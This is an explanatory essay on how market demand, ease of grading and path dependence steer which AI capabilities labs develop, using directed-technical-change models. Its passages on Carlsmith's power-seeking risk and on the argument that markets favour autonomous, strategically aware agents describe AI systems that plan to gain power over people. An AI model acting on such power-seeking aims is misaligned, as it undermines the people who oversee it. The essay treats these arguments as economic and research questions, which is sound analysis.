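# How market demand steers which AI capabilities get developed first

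## What the question is, and the ideas needed to follow it

Induced innovation is the hypothesis that prices and demand influence which inventions people make, as well as how many. Economists first used it to explain why so much machinery saves labour, and later applied it to farming and energy. It could also apply to the companies that build large AI models, because they have limited computing power and staff, sell what they build, and have some choice over what each new model will be good at. If it does, customers' willingness to pay should affect which abilities these companies develop first.

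A company with a fixed research budget and one new model to train could spend the money on making the model finish software projects, which means reading an existing program, changing it, running the tests and repairing whatever broke. Or it could make the model good with distressed customers, such as a widow trying to close her husband's bank account. If the company chooses software, the reason may be that employers pay software engineers well, so a model that can do part of their work commands a high price. Or the reason may be that a program either passes its tests or fails them, so the company can grade huge numbers of practice attempts cheaply, while nobody has a cheap and reliable way to grade whether the widow felt helped.

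Both explanations predict the same choice, but they differ over what would happen if prices changed. If handling distressed customers suddenly became three times as valuable, a company that follows demand would shift much of its budget toward that work, while a company held back because the work is hard to grade might shift very little. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, describe AI as a "directional" technology, strong in some tasks and weak in others. They note that the direction may respond to training data and to market incentives, but leave open how much each contributes.

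### The abilities in question

Agentic capability is the ability to use tools to complete a task with many steps, with little supervision. Software developers need it to add a feature to a program, bookkeepers to close the month's accounts, and paralegals to assemble the documents for a lawsuit. Much of the skill is continuing to work toward the goal when small things go wrong.

Strategic capability is the ability to plan over long periods, anticipate how others will respond and revise the plan. Campaign managers, military planners and executives who set prices against a rival rely on it because, unlike in bookkeeping, other people react to their plans.

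These two groups roughly match two terms from the literature on AI risk. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) focuses on systems that combine advanced capabilities with "agentic planning" and "strategic awareness". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates agentic planning as forming plans to reach goals and carrying them out, guided by some picture of how the world works. Strategic awareness is narrower than strategic capability. It requires that this picture include a reasonably accurate account of the effects of gaining and keeping power over people, so a system could be very good at setting airline fares without having it.

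Interpersonal service capability is the ability to do work whose value lies in dealing with a person, such as support, teaching, care, selling or companionship. Saylor Academy's *Job Skills* lists the six social skills in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations: coordination, instructing, negotiation, persuasion, service orientation (actively looking for ways to help) and social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and understanding why).

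Negotiation and persuasion don't fit neatly in that list, because a strategist needs them as much as a teacher does. Someone selling a large contract plans for months and guesses at the rival's bid, but must also notice when the buyer has lost interest. *A Review of the Evidence* lists persuasion alongside military and political strategy. Evidence about selling and negotiation therefore bears on both strategic and interpersonal skills. Customer support combines agentic work, such as issuing a refund, with interpersonal work, such as calming the caller. A product sold as "customer service" may do mostly agentic work.

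### How research effort becomes capability

A developer first pre-trains a model by having it learn to predict text across an enormous collection of writing. This improves many abilities at once and gives the developer only loose control over which ones. Post-training, which comes next, is more selective because the developer chooses the kinds of work on which to refine the model. The 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

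Much of the steering happens through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training environment is a simulated task together with its grader.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of what this takes. The team, at the training-data company Surge AI, wanted to make an openly available model better at long office jobs involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. They started with 430 tasks, each with a small program that checked the finished work against a list of criteria. Of these, 403 were usable, and 363 were used for training. At first the model failed so often that pass-or-fail grades were almost useless for training. The team therefore had another model attempt the same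 tasks and trained their own model on 3,000 of its good attempts. They then used reinforcement learning on 64 high-end chips, with eight attempts at each task and partial credit for each criterion met. On 40 similar tasks kept out of training, the model went from solving four to solving eleven.

The chips, task writers and engineers could all have been put to other work. To build an AI that was better at counselling, a company would have needed different exercises and a way to score conversations, which would have been harder to find. A developer "directs" research in the sense that it decides which environments to build or buy and how much computing power to devote to each.

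But the steering is imprecise, because training on one kind of work also affects performance on others. Mehta and colleagues' model improved from 20.5 to 26.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, although its training included no software engineering. On τ²-Bench, where a model serves simulated airline, retail, telecom and banking customers, it rose from 54.8 to 60.1. The team ran the experiment once and reported no confidence intervals, so the sizes of these gains are rough. τ²-Bench also mainly measures whether the agent resolves the case correctly, so the gain there may lie wholly in the refund half of the job.

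Other experiments find unexpected spillovers. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), practice on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, carried over to a simulated science laboratory better than practice in a more realistic household setting did. Planning complexity mattered more than realism. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how computer systems respond to commands. Training it on command-line sessions alone raised its scores for software environments from 52.0 to 63.5 and for web search from 20.2 to 32.0. In all these cases, one tool-using or puzzle-solving skill helped another. The results provide little evidence on whether such practice makes a model a better teacher.

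Benchmark scores show the same pattern on a larger scale. The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, falling only to 0.68 between those from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since a new model beats an old one at nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single general factor captures about half the variation in scores. Models score high on a second, statistically borderline factor if they are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five on this factor are all Anthropic's Claude models.

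The post offers two readings of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so developers can only raise that ability, and customer demand has little influence over which capabilities come first. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and scores rise together because customers want many things and developers pay for each one. The post treats the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. There is little data on interpersonal skill to support either reading, and none of the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in the general factor requires a model to look after anybody.

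Partial spillover can on its own determine which capabilities develop first. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task generates data that also improves machines at neighbouring tasks. If some tasks form a densely connected core, machines take over those tasks quickly, and tasks that receive little useful data from the core are automated later. If coding, search and office work form such a core, with care and teaching at its edge, agentic skills would develop faster than skills for care and teaching, even if buyers had initially wanted both equally.

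### Demand pull and technical opportunity

The claim that prices steer invention goes back to the British economist John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932) he wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", namely the kind that uses less of whatever has become more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than labour for several centuries, and Hicks thought this was why so many inventions saved labour.

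Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, quotes the passage alongside an objection from another economist, W. E. G. Salter. Salter's objection is that a business wants to reduce its total costs, so when wages rise it welcomes any saving and has no special reason to look for one in the wage bill. Later models avoid this objection by focusing on what a profit-seeking inventor would choose to improve, given what the improvement will sell for.

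Jacob Schmookler shifted attention from the price of inputs to the size of the market. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he counted American patents in railroading, farming, paper making and petroleum refining over more than a century. In railroading, the most complete series, patents rose and fell with investment and share prices but usually turned after both: share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Since the rises in invention did not come before the rises in investment, they could hardly have caused them. Schmookler's team also compiled about 1,000 important inventions and looked for what had prompted each. They found no recorded stimulus for most of them. The stimuli they did find were almost always industrial problems, and scientific discoveries in only one or two cases. Schmookler wrote that science had been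 "like a book on a reference shelf", which inventors consulted when they needed it.

The two ideas can favour different AI capabilities. Hicks's logic favours replacing expensive labour, such as software engineers, while Schmookler's favours whatever people buy most of. Far more people teach, nurse, sell and answer telephones than write programs.

Economists came to call Schmookler's position demand pull. The rival view stresses technical opportunity, meaning that knowledge makes some inventions feasible long before others, whatever anyone would pay for them. Rosenberg was its most persistent advocate. In his 1969 article, he accepted that inventors' ultimate motives are economic, but argued that firms always want to cut costs, so this wish cannot explain why a firm works on one problem before another. He looked for the explanation in bottlenecks. In the 1890s, bicycle makers adopted a tool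 that shaped the outside of a wheel hub faster than existing drills could bore the inside, and the mismatch led them to a better drill. By the same logic, if a model writes good code but loses track of a long job, its developers have an obvious problem to work on next.

Rosenberg (1974), in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth*, disputed Schmookler's premise that, given the state of science, inventions are available at the same price in every industry. He argued that they are not, because branches of knowledge develop unevenly. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, made a broader attack. They reviewed a set of widely cited studies that had concluded that demand dominates innovation, and judged their findings "seriously flawed and, in many cases, invalid". Most of the studies defined demand so loosely that it included quite different kinds of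 influence. AcaWiki's summary of the article adds that some of them examined the spread of inventions instead of invention itself. Mowery and Rosenberg held that both supply and demand were crucial, and objected to an exclusive preoccupation with either.

Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, measured how closely patenting follows sales, using patents from 443 large American corporations. An industry's sales alone explained 24 percent of the variation in how many patents it produced. Before running any analysis, Scherer had sorted the industries into seven groups by how rich their knowledge base seemed. Letting the effect of sales differ between these groups raised the share explained to 81 percent. By these estimates, an extra dollar of sales in electronics went with roughly eight times as many patents as one in mechanical industries. Part of that gap may reflect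 patenting habits, which differ a good deal between industries. Fast wage growth, the closest measure in the data to Hicks's spur, showed no stimulating effect.

### Telling demand from ease

Scherer's figures suggest that demand and research productivity multiply. A company's return on a month of research depends on how much improvement the month produces, which is research productivity, and how much that improvement is worth. For AI, a good part of research productivity may depend on checkability, or how easily and reliably a result can be graded. A high return could come from strong demand, easy training, or some of each.

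If demand mainly determines which capabilities get developed first, a health service or school system that offered to pay for AI with better interpersonal skills could expect to get it. If ease of training matters more, the same money would buy little until somebody found a way to grade the work. Demand can also be a result of capability, since customers buy what already works, and coding tools might earn large revenue because coding was easy to train. There are other influences besides demand and ease of training. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that economic models usually attribute the direction of technology to prices or policy and seldom examine leaderboards and benchmark design, which also steer AI research.

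No single kind of evidence separates these influences. A formal model can show which conditions favour agentic skills, but not whether those conditions hold. Arguments from incentives give reasons why buyers should want autonomous systems, but these are only predictions until someone pays for one. The history of medicines, energy and farm machinery is more useful for cause and effect, because economists can sometimes find a change in demand that was unrelated to how hard the invention was. The comparison is limited, though, because improving an AI system at one task can improve it at others, which is not true of a drug. Revenue shows what people pay for among the products on offer, but not demand for products that nobody sells. Usage data also cover people who pay nothing. Surveys can register unmet wants, but respondents do not have to spend money to back up their answers. Company decisions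 have dates, so researchers can check whether a developer turned to coding before or after the money arrived, though the reasons executives give deserve some scepticism. Research spending comes closest to showing where developers direct their effort, but they publish little of it. Measured capabilities record only the outcome, which would look much the same whether buyers or graders had produced it.

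## A model of how a lab divides research between two capabilities

In formal models of directed technical change, profit-seeking researchers choose which technology to improve. Economists have used these models to study graduates' wages, factory robots and electric cars. If agentic and interpersonal AI skills replace the usual two kinds of machine, the models can be used to work out when buyers' spending would draw research toward each skill. The answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another.

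### From firms that cut costs to inventors who sell

In the 1960s several economists tried to express Hicks's remark about relative prices mathematically. In Charles Kennedy's 1964 version, every firm faces a fixed trade-off, which he called the innovation possibilities frontier. The faster the firm learns to save labour, the slower it learns to save capital. The firm picks the mix that lowers its costs fastest. If wages are 70 percent of its costs, a one percent saving in labour is worth more than twice as much as a one percent saving in capital, so the firm works mainly on saving labour.

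*Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) reports that Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus objected to this approach because a firm has no good reason to maximise the current speed of its cost-cutting when it wants profit over many years. It explains that the problem has no solution if the firm maximises profit instead. Doubling a firm's workers and machines doubles its output, and better technology raises output further, so a firm that took market prices as given would always gain by growing. Nordhaus also criticised the theory in 1973 for taking the existing stock of knowledge for granted, although that stock largely determines which inventions are feasible.

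Directed technical change solves the profit problem by separating the people who invent machines from the firms that use them. Firms buy machines at the going price, while inventors have a monopoly on what they invent and choose what to work on by comparing profits. This also answers Salter's objection. Even if an airline doesn't care whether it saves a dollar on fuel or on wages, an engine maker cares a great deal whether airlines spend $1 billion or $10 billion on fuel.

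The newer models only partly address Nordhaus's complaint about knowledge. They let past progress make later progress easier or harder, but the modeller still has to supply the productivity of research in each field. The modeller can therefore use such a model to work out what follows if coding is easier to train than comforting people, but not to explain why it would be.

### The price effect and the market-size effect

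Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) developed a framework he had first published in 1998. One puzzle behind it was that the supply of graduates and their pay advantage over other workers had grown together, although a larger supply would normally reduce that advantage.

*Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (Hémous and Olsen, 2021) presents a compact version of the model. The economy makes two goods, one with graduates and one with less educated workers, and each group has its own machines. A fixed number of scientists choose which group's machines to improve. A scientist who succeeds sells the improved machine as a monopolist until someone else improves it again.

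The scientist's profit rises with the price of the good the machine helps make. This price effect draws research toward improving what is scarce and therefore expensive. Profit also rises with the number of workers who will use the machine. This market-size effect draws research toward improving what people buy or use in the largest quantity.

When more people graduate, these effects conflict. Graduates' tools gain users, but graduates also produce more, so the price of what they make falls. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is above 1, they are substitutes. A modest price cut is then enough to sell the extra output, so the market-size effect is stronger and research moves toward graduates' tools. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements. Buyers then have little use for more of one without more of the other, so the price drops steeply and research moves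 toward tools for the scarcer kind of work. With a high enough elasticity, an influx of graduates draws so much research toward their tools that their relative wage ends up higher than before, which is the model's explanation for the puzzle.

Hémous and Olsen show that the price and market-size effects combine into a single term, relative spending, because spending is price times quantity. The relative reward for working in one field is its relative research productivity multiplied by relative spending.

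### Agentic and interpersonal work in one equation

For AI, let XA be the amount of agentic work available to buyers and XS the amount of interpersonal service. Suppose that the total value buyers get from the two together is

Y = [g·XA^((e−1)/e) + (1−g)·XS^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

Here g is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much agentic work matters, and e is the elasticity of substitution. (When e is exactly 1 the formula breaks down and economists use its limit, in which each kind of work takes a fixed share of spending.)

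If sellers compete, buyers pay for each kind of work what one more unit of it adds to Y. Differentiating gives a price of g·(Y/XA)^(1/e) for agentic work and (1−g)·(Y/XS)^(1/e) for interpersonal work. Dividing one by the other gives the price ratio:

price of A / price of S = (g/(1−g))·(XA/XS)^(−1/e)

The exponent is negative, so agentic work gets relatively cheaper as it becomes more plentiful. Multiplying by the quantity ratio, XA/XS, turns prices into spending:

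spending on A / spending on S = (g/(1−g))·(XA/XS)^((e−1)/e)

In the table below, g = 0.5, so the two kinds of work matter equally. The table shows the results at three values of e when agentic output is four times interpersonal output, and then when it grows to eight times.

| e | Price of agentic work relative to interpersonal, at a fourfold lead | Spending split A to S, fourfold lead | Spending split A to S, eightfold lead |
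|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 20 to 80 | 11 to 89 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 67 to 33 | 74 to 26 |

Buyers have four times as much agentic work as interpersonal work. If e = 0.5, they pay a sixteenth as much per unit for agentic work, so they spend a quarter as much on it in total, and demand shifts research toward the lagging interpersonal skill. If e = 2, they pay half as much per unit, so they spend twice as much on agentic work. The reward for improving the leading skill then grows with its lead, and the lead widens unless something else limits it.

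The fourfold lead is chosen for convenience, because there is no natural unit for comparing closed accounts with comforted widows. Changing the units changes g but not e. The way the split changes as agentic output grows is therefore much more informative than the split at any one moment.

Spending matters to a researcher because, at the margin, making a skill one percent more productive adds value equal to one percent of what buyers spend on it. The developer may not be able to collect that value, especially when the two kinds of work are complements. In the case with e = 0.5, doubling agentic output from four to eight raises total value by 11 percent but reduces total spending on agentic work by 38 percent. A company that sold all the agentic work in the world would therefore lose revenue by improving it, while a company with rivals still gains by winning their customers. In the model of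 Hémous and Olsen, a successful inventor likewise displaces the previous seller. The incentive to improve a product whose price is falling thus depends on competition between developers.

### Baumol's cost disease and bottleneck tasks

The 20-to-80 case is a version of Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories produce far more per worker. Musicians' wages must roughly keep up with wages elsewhere or people would stop becoming musicians, so concerts grow expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people want concerts anyway, a rising share of spending goes to the activity that has improved least. Teaching and nursing are the usual modern examples.

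Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017, in a growth model where production needs many tasks and machines gradually take over more of them. When the tasks are complements, growth can be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however good the machines become at everything else. The two-capability formula behaves the same way. With e = 0.5, g = 0.5 and interpersonal output fixed at 1, agentic output of 4 gives a total value of 1.6, and unlimited agentic output would raise it only to 2. Keeping agentic output at 4 and doubling interpersonal output would raise it to 2.67. With e = 2 there is no such ceiling, and raising agentic output alone from 4 to 16 lifts the total from 2.25 to 6.25.

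High spending on an expensive, lagging activity gives inventors a reason to improve it, as a reader of Hicks might expect. But resistance to improvement, which makes the activity expensive, also makes research on it unrewarding. Baumol's string quartet, for example, has long been relatively expensive and still needs four players. High spending on interpersonal work would therefore pull AI research toward it only if a month of that research produced enough progress.

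### Research productivity and the share a developer keeps

This gives the main relation in the model:

private return to research on a skill ∝ spending on it × research productivity × share captured

The formula measures research productivity in percentage improvements. The share captured, or appropriability, is the fraction of the value created that the developer collects as revenue.

In the 20-to-80 case, if a lab captures the same share of the value from both capabilities and research on each is equally productive, a dollar spent on interpersonal skills earns four times as much as a dollar spent on agentic skills. Agentic research becomes the better investment once it is more than four times as productive. It could plausibly be that productive, because it is easier to check whether code works than whether a reply comforts someone.

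Developers may capture only a small share of the value of either skill. Nordhaus later studied American innovation between 1948 and 2001 and concluded that producers captured only "a minuscule fraction" of the social returns, as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*. If that holds for AI, small differences between the two shares could matter a great deal, because the comparison depends only on their ratio. If the shares were equal, a developer would prefer agentic research once it was four times as productive as interpersonal research. If the developer kept 4 percent of the value of agentic work and 2 percent of the value of interpersonal work, twice as productive would be enough.

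Either skill could have the higher capture. If an agent closes a company's monthly accounts, its developer can base the price on a bookkeeper's salary. Much of the benefit of good tutoring comes years later, when the student earns more or is a better-informed citizen, and nobody pays the tutor's developer for that. But customers may find it hard to leave an AI companion that has learned a lot about them, which would let its seller charge more.

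The relation also shows how agentic skills could come first even when demand favours interpersonal ones. Suppose e = 0.5, capture is equal, both skills start level, and agentic research is eight times as productive at every stage. Buyers initially split their spending equally between the two skills, so agentic research earns eight times as much and receives the whole research budget. As the agentic lead grows, spending shifts steadily toward interpersonal work, but agentic research remains the better investment until the lead reaches eight to one, when the returns equalise. After that, the two skills improve at the same rate, and interpersonal research receives eight ninths of the budget because each step takes eight times as much research.

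That all-or-nothing pattern does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) proves for a similar two-sector model that all scientists work on whichever technology is behind its long-run position relative to the other. Real companies hedge and have specialists who can't switch fields quickly, so their shift would be more gradual. Still, someone who watched only the early years of this example would see heavy spending on agentic research and might wrongly conclude that buyers cared little for interpersonal service.

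### When a lead feeds itself

The example assumed that a skill never gets harder to improve as it advances, but it usually does, at least relative to a neglected skill. Acemoglu models this with a path-dependence parameter, δ, between 0 and 1. At 1, each technology builds only on its own past, so one that is far ahead is as easy to improve by another percent as one that is behind. At 0, knowledge from both technologies helps each of them equally, so the lagging one benefits from advances in the leading one and catches up more easily.

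With this change, the relative return to agentic research varies with (XA/XS)^(δ − 1/e). A lead in one capability raises the relative return to further research on it only when the exponent is positive, which requires δ × e to be greater than 1. Substitutability alone is no longer enough, since with e = 2, path dependence (δ) must also exceed 0.5.

When δ × e is below 1, research eventually settles into a stable pattern with a fixed ratio of agentic to interpersonal output. That ratio equals the agentic advantage in weight, productivity and capture, raised to the power e/(1 − δe). If agentic research is twice as productive and δ is 0.25, agentic output ends up about one and a half times interpersonal output when e = 0.5, and sixteen times when e = 2. Easy substitution greatly magnifies a skill's advantage, whether that advantage comes from better graders or richer buyers.

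Acemoglu's estimates of δ for other technologies are low: 0.23 to 0.24 for automation, 0.14 to 0.19 for cars with clean and dirty engines, and 0.07 or less for medical research. At 0.24, the elasticity would have to be above four for one technology's lead over the other to keep growing. But these estimates come from patents and medical articles, and δ for AI could be higher or lower. The spillover that Mehta and colleagues found from office practice to simulated customer service would suggest a low δ if it extended beyond the tool-using part of the job.

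Using a technique can also strengthen path dependence. According to Acemoglu, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1969 that technical progress is often local, meaning that a firm gets better at the technique it uses, and perhaps at similar ones, but not at techniques it has never tried. A developer with a million customers running coding agents learns every day where the agents fail, but learns much less about how to reassure a frightened patient.

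Whether a lead reinforces itself affects how hard it is to redirect research. In the climate model that Hémous and Olsen review, clean and dirty energy are substitutes, dirty energy starts ahead, and each builds on its own past advances. Without intervention, inventors keep improving fossil-fuel technology because a better part for a coal plant has a much larger market than one for a solar panel. A strong enough carbon tax or research subsidy moves them to clean energy, and once clean technology has caught up, the market keeps them there. If the government waits, the gap widens and the intervention becomes more expensive.

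By the same reasoning, a health service that paid generously for caring AI for ten years could permanently change the direction of research if the two capabilities were substitutes with strong path dependence. If they were complements, the payments would make progress happen sooner, but after the payments stopped, the balance between the capabilities would drift back to where it had been heading before.

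### The developer as its own customer

The discussion so far covers only what outsiders pay. AI companies also use their own models in research and engineering. Drug companies have no similar internal demand, because their drugs don't help their chemists work faster.

Better research agents could speed up work on every skill. An agent that writes training code, runs experiments and builds graders is useful whether the next project is about spreadsheets or bedside manner. If it speeds up both lines equally, it leaves their relative productivity unchanged, which might suggest that own use makes no difference to the direction. But the company gets the speed-up only by improving agentic capability, so the benefit belongs on that side of the ledger:

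return to agentic research ∝ its research productivity × (captured sales + value of own use)

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from agentic products and $40 million from interpersonal ones, and spends $50 million on research. A one percent improvement in either skill adds about one percent to the revenue from it, which is $100,000 for agentic and $400,000 for interpersonal. If the one percent improvement in agents also makes the company's research half a percent more productive, that adds another $250,000 a year in value. Agentic research then has to be only about 1.15 times as productive as interpersonal research to be the better choice, instead of four times. The company also keeps all of the benefit from using its own agents, because it doesn't have to share it with a customer through a lower price. If it sells the same agents to rival laboratories, though, it loses some of the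 competitive advantage.

The size of the own-use term depends on how much research speeds up when agents improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates this from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has gone with about 9 percent higher research productivity, and the paper suggests this figure has been rising. In its model, the figure would have to exceed 15 percent for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. Own-use demand can affect how a lab divides its research even when the feedback is weaker than that. In the example above, a half-percent gain was enough to offset most of a fourfold difference in sales.

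Bottlenecks limit this too, for the reason Aghion, Jones and Jones gave for the whole economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into tasks that AI can perform and tasks that only people can, and allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Cunningham and colleagues list scarce human judgement, computing power for experiments and good data among the things that could hold research back while agents improve. For interpersonal skills, the scarce input may be people who can tell good care from bad. Faster coding agents would then help research on interpersonal skills less than research on coding, so a lab's use of its own agents would also shift relative productivity towards coding.

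Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capabilities, which help optimise AI research, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A company could become very good at making its own training runs more efficient without producing much that a hospital or law firm wants. Own-use demand may therefore favour a fairly specialised set of agentic skills over agentic skills in general.

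### Could the market choose the wrong direction?

A developer that follows these incentives maximises its own return, which can differ from what is best for everyone. In Acemoglu's model, differences in markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs, can move the market away from what a planner maximising total welfare would choose, because a high markup attracts more research than the product's value justifies. Externalities, which are harms or benefits to people outside the sale, can do the same.

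Acemoglu illustrates markups with medicine, where treatments used after someone falls ill have higher markups than prevention. Using accounts of listed companies, he estimates markups of about 170 percent for treatment and 46 percent for prevention. Together with his other estimates, this implies that the best ratio of treatment technology to preventive technology is less than half the market's ratio. For automation, the externality is that workers who lose good jobs lose more in pay than society saves in labour. The best ratio of automation to other technology is about a fifth below the market's, and the gap costs roughly one percent of consumption. With a more conservative estimate of what displaced workers lose, the cost falls to 0.2 percent. Acemoglu asks for "ample caution" with all these numbers, and the company accounts behind the markup figures mix several lines of business.

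In the AI version, unequal capture of value replaces unequal markups. Suppose developers keep twice as large a share of the value of agentic work as of the other capability, and ignore path dependence. The market's agentic lead is 1.4 times what a planner would choose if e = 0.5, and four times if e = 2. A mistake in the direction of research matters much more when the two kinds of work are substitutes, because scarcity does less to correct it.

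In *The wrong kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) apply this line of thought to AI. They argue that developers are inclined to use AI for further automation, and may therefore miss a "right" kind of AI with better economic and social results. They blame earlier automation for stagnating demand for labour, rising inequality and slower productivity growth. In his later article, Acemoglu adds a reason unrelated to buyers, which is that many AI researchers regard matching humans at a task as the most prestigious achievement. This goal, which he traces to Alan Turing, draws effort away from tools that would make workers more useful. In the model, this would mean that researchers misjudge how productive each line of research is, or that they gain reputation from work customers don't pay for.

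One reply is that nobody outside the market is likely to choose better. Acemoglu cites the long record of governments failing to pick winners. He would leave experimentation to companies and have policy correct only measurable distortions, such as pollution or excessive markups. These don't include the prestige of matching human performance, and he concedes that it is hard to tell a fad from justified enthusiasm. A sceptic could fairly say that this removes the part of the argument most specific to AI.

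Technologies are also hard to sort into those that replace people and those that help them, because the classification depends on whose job one considers. Satellite navigation automated the knowledge of streets that London taxi drivers spent years acquiring. This was bad for those drivers, but it let many other people drive for a living.

Both agentic and interpersonal skills can be used to automate work or to assist workers. An agent that prepares reconciliations can assist a bookkeeper, and an AI that is warm and patient on the phone can replace a support team. So even if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, it doesn't follow that agentic AI is the wrong kind and interpersonal AI the right one.

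### Which tools workers take up

The equation for Y treats all buyers as a single customer, but many of them are individual workers deciding whether a tool is worth using. Koren and colleagues model that decision. A worker has limited time and attention, and supervising an AI tool uses some of both. Each task has a shadow price, which is the extra output the worker would gain if they could do slightly more of it. The tool performs tasks in a fixed mix. Koren and colleagues prove that the worker adopts the tool when an hour of supervising it produces more value, measured at those shadow prices, than an hour of working alone.

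A task's shadow price can be very different from its share of the working day. It is high when the job requires the task and the worker finds it difficult. A nurse may spend most of each shift with patients and be good at it, but struggle with the records. That nurse would get more value from a record-keeping agent than from a bedside companion. A programmer who dreads client calls might instead want a tool that helps with conversation. A job full of human contact can therefore create demand for agentic tools, so counting jobs or hours by type is a poor guide to what buyers will pay for.

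Adoption can also spread quickly once a tool becomes good enough. Koren and colleagues represent tools as directions, with two unrelated tasks 90 degrees apart. At the minimum useful capability, a worker accepts only a tool that points exactly along the shadow prices. If the tool is 1 percent better than that, the worker accepts any direction within 8 degrees of the shadow prices, and if it is 10 percent better, within about 25 degrees. A developer that improves its agents a little might therefore gain customers in neighbouring kinds of work it hadn't targeted, which would make a general improvement more attractive than the two-capability model implies.

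The result also implies that, at unchanged shadow prices, a tool that arrives later has to be better to be worth adopting, because a worker who already uses one tool gets more done in an hour. But shadow prices also change, which can help or hurt the later tool. For example, if a coding agent leaves client calls as the only hard part of the job, help with calls becomes more valuable. The theorem assumes that the worker maximises output and takes the available tools as given, so it explains which tools would find users but not which ones developers choose to build.

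### Is the elasticity above or below one?

Knowing the value of e would settle a good part of the argument. Acemoglu estimates the corresponding number for other pairs of technologies by measuring how far research moved when ageing workforces, disease or fuel prices changed demand. He finds about 1.7 to 1.9 for automation against other industrial technology, 1.1 for research on different diseases, and 2.5 to 2.7 for clean against dirty cars. These are all above 1, but studies of farming found that plant breeders worked hardest on crops damaged by heat or erosion, which he reads as a sign of a value below 1. None of the estimates is for agentic against interpersonal work, and they vary too much between fields to use their average for e.

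Estimating e for AI directly would require an event that changed either the supply of one kind of work or the demand for it, but not both, and a record of how spending responded. A related estimate shows why this is difficult. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses detailed records to estimate how software developers' use of AI text per request responds to its price. Depending on the statistical method, a 1 percent price rise went with a fall of about 0.12 percent or a rise of 0.19 percent, so even the direction was uncertain. This was because developers sent their more complex jobs to more capable models, which mixed the effect of price with the effect of quality. Comparing spending on agents with spending on AI tutors would raise the same problem, because both products get better while their prices fall.

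Without an estimate of the elasticity, we can still look at how the two kinds of work combine in particular jobs. In a support call about a wrongly cancelled pension, they look like complements. Sympathy is little use unless the payment is corrected, and a caller who hangs up in anger may not notice the correction. Elsewhere they look like substitutes. Online check-in replaced a conversation at the airport desk, and most passengers don't seem to miss talking to an agent. Substitution tends to be easier in the long run, because companies can redesign services around what machines do cheaply. The elasticity may therefore start below 1 and later rise above it. Research would then be drawn first toward the lagging interpersonal skill and later away from it.

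People also supply interpersonal services. If AI makes office work cheap and the public spends more on teaching and care as a result, much of that money could go to teachers and carers. An AI developer would earn a share only if its product could do their work or they bought it to help them. Spending on interpersonal work is therefore an upper limit on what developers could earn from building AI for it. How much of it they could earn depends on a second elasticity, that of substitution between people and machines doing the same job, which could be low where buyers value having a person there.

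## The argument that buyers will pay for autonomous, planning systems

Models of directed technical change take buyers' preferences as given. Writers on AI risk have tried to predict those preferences, and several expect buyers to favour systems that act on their own. Branwen (2016) made a version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, years before companies began selling coding agents.

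A tool AI gives information and leaves every action to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. An agent AI takes the actions itself, as a self-driving car does. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool, which would be extremely useful and much safer. Branwen replied that tools would lose to agents in any competitive market. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* adds that there will be strong incentives to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works. Together, the argument runs:

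1. Buyers want results, and value predictions or advice only as a means to them.
2. A person who has to approve each action slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the AI improves.
3. A system that can act also learns better, so agents will surpass tools even at answering questions.
4. Many valuable tasks, such as running a business or a military campaign, require plans based on a realistic picture of the world, including who has power in it.
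5. Therefore buyers who use agents will outcompete those who use tools, and developers have strong incentives to build autonomous systems that plan strategically.

Branwen makes the claims about results, delay and learning, and Carlsmith the one about planning.

### Results, delay and learning

The claim that buyers want results rather than advice is mostly an appeal to common sense. Branwen writes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want", because someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination and someone who asks for a stock tip wants the money.

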